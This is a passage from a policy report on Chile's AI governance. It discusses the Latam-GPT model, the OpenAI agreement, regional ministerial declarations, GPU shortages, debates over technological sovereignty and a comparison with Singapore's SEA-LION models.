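That is defensible, because a banking regulator knows more about loans than a new AI agency would, and Chile would avoid paying for another institution. But existing laws may not cover some harms, and then nobody could impose a penalty. It is also unclear whether the substitute keeps any of the older bans, such as the one on social scoring.

The critics raised these worries before they had seen the final text. Corvalán reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) that experts warned the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. A column in El Mostrador, *El Gobierno ya eligió su camino en la IA* (2026), accepted that the government was entitled to prefer lighter rules and more infrastructure, but asked it to defend that choice openly and say where the limits would be. Gandolfi was more concerned about the delay.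 He judges any law by whether it both protects people and lets Chile develop its own AI capabilities.

The tax incentives and the rules on using copyrighted works are still unsettled, and both affect CENIA. The substitute leaves the incentives for later debate, so the finance ministry seems to have prevailed for now. If the law lets anyone train on copyrighted works without permission, CENIA could enlarge its corpus cheaply, but so could OpenAI and Google. If developers need permission, CENIA's agreements with libraries and universities become more valuable.

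### OpenAI para Chile

On 16 November 2026, while the Senate waited for her amendment, Lincolao signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The agreement, "OpenAI para Chile", is part of the company's OpenAI for Countries programme. Lincolao said it made Chile the first Latin American country to work directly with OpenAI in this way.

CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo para capacitar a funcionarios* (2026) describes three lines of work under the agreement with OpenAI. The science ministry will explore using AI in its administration and can ask OpenAI for advice and support with new models. Public employees will get practical training suited to their jobs, which may include checking results and protecting sensitive information. Chilean start-ups may get mentoring and access to OpenAI's programmes and technology.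 A committee expected to meet monthly will choose the priorities, and other public bodies can join as their powers and budgets allow.

The partners plan to judge success by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. These are sensible measures of a public service, but they would not show whether Chile had become better able to build AI or change suppliers.

No sums have been made public, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI is giving its services away, offering a discount or preparing to sell licences. The reference to budgets suggests that some agencies may eventually pay. The terms for data are equally unclear. 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) lists data protection among the aims and health among the areas where the agreement should help, so it matters where OpenAI would store public records and whether it could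 train on them.

It was also somewhat unclear who in the ministry would carry out the work. Lincolao made the announcement during a dispute with her undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, who opposed a series of dismissals, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *En medio de la crisis en Ciencia, Lincolao anuncia acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026).

The agreement can be read as contradicting the aim of sovereignty. If ministries train their staff on ChatGPT and reorganise their procedures around it, switching to another system will be expensive, even if joining was free. Start-ups that build on OpenAI's hosted models will depend on a service that the company can reprice or withdraw, unlike a downloaded copy of Latam-GPT. CENIA also built Latam-GPT partly for government offices, which will now be learning to use a competitor.

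Lincolao reads it the other way. After the signing she said that Chileans were "not passengers" but "creators of sovereign technology". Her view is defensible. Latam-GPT did much worse than newer models on academic subjects in Araujo's tests, so an official who needs help with a difficult report is probably better off with one of OpenAI's models. Employees who learn to check an AI system's answers can use that skill with any model. Nothing published about the memorandum prevents a ministry from running Latam-GPT on its own servers for records that should not leave the ministry. CENIA would also find it hard to object to American partners on principle, because it had signed an agreement with Microsoft a month earlier.

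Boric's officials wanted the region to develop its own AI technology. Lincolao's phrase "create with it" also covers a Chilean company that builds medical software on an American model. By that standard, the OpenAI agreement is entirely consistent with her aims, but it is much harder to reconcile with the previous government's wish to reduce dependence on other countries.

The two approaches could complement each other if Chile also kept paying for a local alternative, but there is little sign yet that it will. Neither Kast nor Lincolao seems to have publicly mentioned Latam-GPT since taking office. They may just not want to promote a predecessor's project, and the 2027 budget will matter more to CENIA than a speech. The ministry could answer part of the criticism before then by publishing the memorandum, especially any terms on training with public data and on what happens when an agency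 wants to leave.

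## Regional declarations and the dispute over technological sovereignty

If Chile's government stops funding Latam-GPT, other governments in the region could share the cost. Their ministers have promised to cooperate on AI in a series of non-binding declarations since 2023. But none of these declarations clearly mentioned Latam-GPT until November 2026, when one listed it among existing projects.

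### What the ministers agreed

| Meeting | Countries | Models, data and computing | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 | Better data, safe data sharing, shared computing | Not named |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 | Exchange of good practice on models in Spanish and Portuguese; possible cooperation on computing | Not named |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | Not listed in the declaration | A roadmap with infrastructure among its five priorities | Not named |
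| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | A regional standard for data infrastructure; studies and workshops | Not in the OECD's summary |
| Madrid, November 2026 | Ibero-American states, without Argentina and Paraguay | Federated data, a shared base for models, cooperation on computing | Named as an existing asset |

In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), ministers made most of the case for a regional model before CENIA had one to present. They wanted autonomy and independence in decisions about AI, and solutions developed within the region. They objected to Latin Americans serving merely as suppliers of raw data and cheap manual labelling. They also recommended sharing infrastructure and computing.

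PortusOnline's *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) lists the 20 countries at the meeting, including Brazil, Mexico and Saint Lucia, and InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes 20 nations as signatories. The countries' firmest decision was to set up a Chilean-led working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council.

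The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) contains the most specific commitment on models. Its 17 participants, which did not include Mexico, promised to exchange good practices for building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese, using data that reflects the region's cultures. A government could keep that promise without building or funding a model. Cuba entered a reservation to a paragraph crediting bodies such as the Inter-American Development Bank, because some of them do not represent every country in the region.

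Two months later, in the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers approved a common roadmap to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". They also stressed each country's right to set its own policy. The ministers made the working group permanent, transferred its leadership from Chile to Uruguay and promised to hold a summit every year, although the next one took place 20 months later.

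In Santo Domingo, four months after Latam-GPT's launch, governments gave themselves 12 months to carry out a new roadmap, according to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). Much of the roadmap concerns disinformation and training, though it also includes the data standard. The Dominican Republic chairs the working group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, pointed out in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that the agreement does not contain the word "sovereignty". The council planned in Santiago seems to have been dropped too, since neither the Montevideo text nor the OECD's summary mentions it.

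The Madrid agreement is the most useful to CENIA. On 3 November 2026, the day before a summit of Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese leaders, ministers launched an Ibero-American AI alliance. *Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial* (Triana, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which countries would develop their own adaptations on a shared technological base. It would draw on Latam-GPT, Spain's ALIA models, Portugal's AMALIA and Brazil's SoberanIA. In the accompanying declaration, ministers committed to promoting "technological sovereignty" and secure data exchange, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

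Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from both documents. Argentine institutions nevertheless contributed to Latam-GPT. A university can evidently help build a regional model even if its government declines to endorse such documents. This makes the project more resilient, but it also means that a country's place on the list of 15 does not show that its government is committed.

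### Who decides about Latam-GPT

None of these agreements gives a country any say over the model. CENIA does not appear to have published rules that give partners votes, board seats or a veto over how it uses their data. In practice CENIA makes the decisions, including signing the memorandum with Microsoft. TeleSemana noted that the memorandum leaves open the terms on which others may access, modify or reuse the model. A regional board would presumably have wanted to settle those terms before signing.

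Partners have some power. A national library can refuse to supply more text, and anyone who dislikes CENIA's choices can download the weights and change their own copy. But they cannot change the shared version, and a library cannot take back text already used in training, because that text has altered the model's parameters. Reliably removing its influence would mean retraining the model without it.

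The Madrid alliance's plan for data is better in this respect. Triana describes a federated space rather than a single database, with each country deciding what to share and on what conditions. A country could, for example, let developers use its text to train only models with open weights. It would have to set that condition before sharing the text, and someone would have to check that developers complied.

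CENIA has a reasonable defence. A team with $550,000 could hardly have run a 15-country board, and ministers would not have chosen a base model quickly, given that they took 20 months to hold an annual summit. Most partners are institutions, so it isn't obvious that votes should go to countries. Still, CENIA could publish its decision rules at almost no cost and consult contributors before choosing its next base model. Until it does something like this, Latam-GPT is more accurately described as supplied by the region than governed by it.

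### 8.5 GPUs per million people

Ministers have done less about shared computing than the case for it warrants. The 2026 edition of ILIA, the regional AI index, counts 8.5 GPUs per million people in Latin America. The average in five reference countries is 244.7, almost 29 times as many. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs.

If the region has about 650 million people, this comes to roughly 5,500 GPUs, with fewer than 700 outside Brazil. The 128 chips in Florez's estimate for training Latam-GPT would be nearly a fifth of the GPUs outside Brazil.

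CENIA writes ILIA with the UN's regional economic commission and has an interest in more public computing, so some caution about the index is warranted here too. But its GPU figures are hardly favorable to Chile, even though it ranks the country first.

Matching the reference countries would take about 150,000 more GPUs. At the $43,000 per installed H100 used earlier, that would cost around $6.6 billion, more than a working group on ethics could fund. A shared cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $43 million, or less than $3 million each for 15 countries, excluding electricity and staff. It could repeat Meta's training of Llama 3.1 70B in about ten months. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than the politics of choosing a site, dividing up the machine's time and paying to replace it a few years later.

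So far the proposals are vague. The Santiago ministers favoured shared use in principle, the Cartagena ministers encouraged exchanges, and the Santo Domingo roadmap offers studies and workshops. The Madrid alliance includes cooperation on access to computing, but Triana's report gives no budget or number of chips. Since Brazil owns most of the existing machines and has its own language model, the other countries would also need to offer it something in return, such as data or money for new hardware.

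### European rules or lighter ones

Governments could instead pool their regulatory power. A common law would give companies one set of requirements for a very large market, but the region is split between two models. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024, and Peru adopted risk-based rules in 2025. El Salvador passed a much less restrictive law that year to promote AI. In Chile, a single bill has included both approaches.

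The European model spreads partly because companies that want to sell in Europe must follow its rules, a process known as the Brussels effect. Europe also promotes its approach directly. According to MinTIC, Colombia's technology ministry, panellists at the Cartagena summit discussed risk-based regulation and stressed the importance of the digital alliance between the European Union and Latin America.

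*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes critics who think European rules may fit poorly in countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. Enforcement capacity is the most serious concern, because a duty to audit high-risk systems protects nobody if the regulator has no auditors. But a country that copies the United States or Singapore instead is also importing its rules. A government exercises sovereignty when it chooses rules it can enforce and later change, and it could do so with either the European model or one of these alternatives.

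Differences between national rules are mostly an inconvenience for Latam-GPT. A company that uses it to screen job applicants might need an audit in one country and no special measures in another. The declarations do little to change this, since the ministers in Montevideo expressly left policy to each country.

### The case for technological sovereignty

Okolo and Raji see dependence as a cycle. Rich countries have the computing power and money to attract researchers, who build the models that everyone else then has to use. The same countries and companies then set the technical standards. The United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres. The Latinoamérica21 opinion piece *Latin America off the AI map* calls the cultural side of this dependence "algorithmic colonialism", meaning that the values of English-speaking countries come to dominate how people write and think.

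But dependence on a few companies does not by itself justify building a new model. Derechos Digitales' *Inteligencia artificial y autonomía digital* recommends running AI locally to reduce reliance on large platforms and keep more control over data. A school could run Latam-GPT locally, but it could also run Gemma, which is smaller and scored higher on most of Araujo's tests.

The argument about local knowledge has better evidence. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the sources people see when they ask about current events. They selected 1,901 events from nine countries, drawing on both the most and the least reported in each. All took place between late April and late May 2025, after the training data of every tested model ended, so the models would probably have to search the web. The researchers asked three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo)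 and four AI systems (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) about the events, varying the language and the user's location.

Across 49,207 requests, the AI systems generally returned less diverse news sources than the search engines did. For local users, 41.3% of the search engines' news results were local, compared with roughly 30% to 38% of the AI systems' results. The pattern was inconsistent for other users, such as tourists and people living abroad.

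Foreign coverage is sometimes appropriate, since 771 of the events involved more than one country. This may help explain why the search engines' share was low, but not why the AI systems did worse on the same events. The study measured where the news came from, not whether the answers were right.

This evidence gives only limited support to Latam-GPT. Most of the shortfall in local news already existed in ordinary search, and it depends on which pages a system finds and selects. Training a model on books from Peru's libraries would not make it retrieve today's Peruvian newspapers. A regional search index might do more, and so might agreements that require AI companies to show local publishers. But retrieval can't fully replace training either. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which web search made Gemini only slightly more accurate on cultural questions and more likely to choose stereotyped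 answers.

Bargaining power is a third reason to want sovereignty. The region accounts for 14% of global traffic to AI platforms, which makes it the third-largest market, but it has little influence over their design. A government that can turn down a supplier gets better terms, and a working local model makes its threat to do so more credible. At present the threat is weak because Latam-GPT is well behind the leading models. Governments might gain more by buying together, since a supplier would be more concerned about losing several national contracts than one. The Cartagena ministers promised to seek coordinated positions in international forums, but coordinating purchases would require much more.

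### Sovereignty from a supplier

Technology companies now sell governments products marketed as a way to gain the sovereignty they want. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) lists "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models among these products. It compares this trade with American and British oil companies' operations in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry. Concession agreements gave those companies exclusive rights over oil-producing land, so although the host country was formally sovereign, a foreign firm controlled the resource on which its economy depended.

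Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies bought something from the host country, while AI companies present themselves as sellers. Oil fields also stay in place, so a government can eventually seize the wells. A government that nationalised a data centre would get the building and chips, but it would still need foreign suppliers for the next generation of chips. In that sense, AI dependence may be harder to escape than oil dependence was.

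CENIA has Latam-GPT's weights and can move them, so neither Amazon nor Microsoft holds anything like a concession. The closer parallel is with data, because the region could give away valuable text and then pay for products that companies have improved with it. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier actually transfers and tracing data as a resource. CENIA could apply the first recommendation to its Microsoft agreement by checking whether its engineers could run and retrain the model without Microsoft when the agreement ends.

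The US government wants other countries to build with American technology. In July 2025, an executive order by President Trump made it policy to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to applications, and reduce dependence on technology from US adversaries. That December, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, presented Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains, as a way of "ensuring aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow". He included models and critical minerals in that ecosystem.

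This leaves room for a project like Latam-GPT, which uses an American base model and American clouds, but less for independence from the United States as a goal. Washington's offer gives its partners better technology sooner than they could build it. The drawback appears when interests diverge, because a government that is "aligned" today may not be after its next election or America's.

### Duplication, water and rights

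The Madrid alliance's list illustrates the complaint that costs are duplicated. Spain, Portugal, Brazil and Chile are all backing language models in overlapping languages, while private companies release better general models every few months. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's head, replies that Latam-GPT does not seek to compete with other initiatives, according to Bove (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial*. The duplication has been cheap in Latam-GPT's case, but it would be much harder to defend if each country trained its own model from scratch. This is the best argument for the alliance's shared base.

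The environmental objection is weak against Latam-GPT and stronger against the policies around it. At roughly one kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, Latam-GPT's 140,000 or so GPU hours used about 140 megawatt-hours, as much as some 60 Chilean households use in a year. The machine planned for Arica would use several times that much electricity if it ran all year. Arica is one of the driest places on earth, so it also matters how much water the cooling system needs.

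In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled Google's permit for a large commercial data centre in Santiago over its effect on groundwater, and the company then said it would redesign the project to use air cooling. The dispute suggests that local law can change how a foreign company builds. A government that offers tax breaks for servers, as Lincolao's ministry proposed, has a reason to settle the rules on data centres' water use first.

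Critics concerned with human rights doubt that local control is enough. Globethics (2026) published the position of 30 civil-society and academic organisations, which want AI governance to be inclusive and founded on human rights. A state can monitor its citizens with its own model as easily as with a foreign one, and the governments at the Santiago summit included those of Cuba and Venezuela. Luciana Benotti, a language-model specialist in Argentina, warns that if schools and media adopt AI carelessly, they may bring in systems that homogenise thinking and erase regional historical memory. A local model could reduce this risk, but it would not make schools more careful about how they adopt AI.

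Supporters can answer that researchers may inspect open weights, whereas a company can keep a hosted model closed. This is a real advantage, though it would be greater if CENIA published the corpus. In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, Franco Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital-rights group Access Now describes Latam-GPT as made by and for Latin America, and treats its launch as a reason to ask which steps the region should prioritize. On rights, the first step is probably a regulator with enough staff to investigate complaints, whichever model caused them.

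### SEA-LION, a shared model with one owner

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has already built similar models for Southeast Asia, called SEA-LION. It trained the first versions from scratch and later adapted foreign models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Yew and colleagues note that supporters have praised SEA-LION for beating leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. A public project can therefore find a niche in languages where it outperforms those companies' models, at least until the companies catch up.

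The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat used Singapore's SEA-LION to build their own model, Sahabat-AI, without needing a vote in Singapore. This is little evidence about shared control, because Singapore funds SEA-LION and decides its direction. In 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for a national language-model programme that builds on SEA-LION, nearly a hundred times the cost of Latam-GPT's first version.

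Latam-GPT has much the same structure, with CENIA in Singapore's place and far less money. Other countries can benefit from a model they do not govern, so the lack of a regional board is less damaging than the lack of a steady funder. A Colombian company could adapt Latam-GPT now, as GoTo and Indosat did with SEA-LION, but it would want to know whether anyone will still be updating the model in two years.
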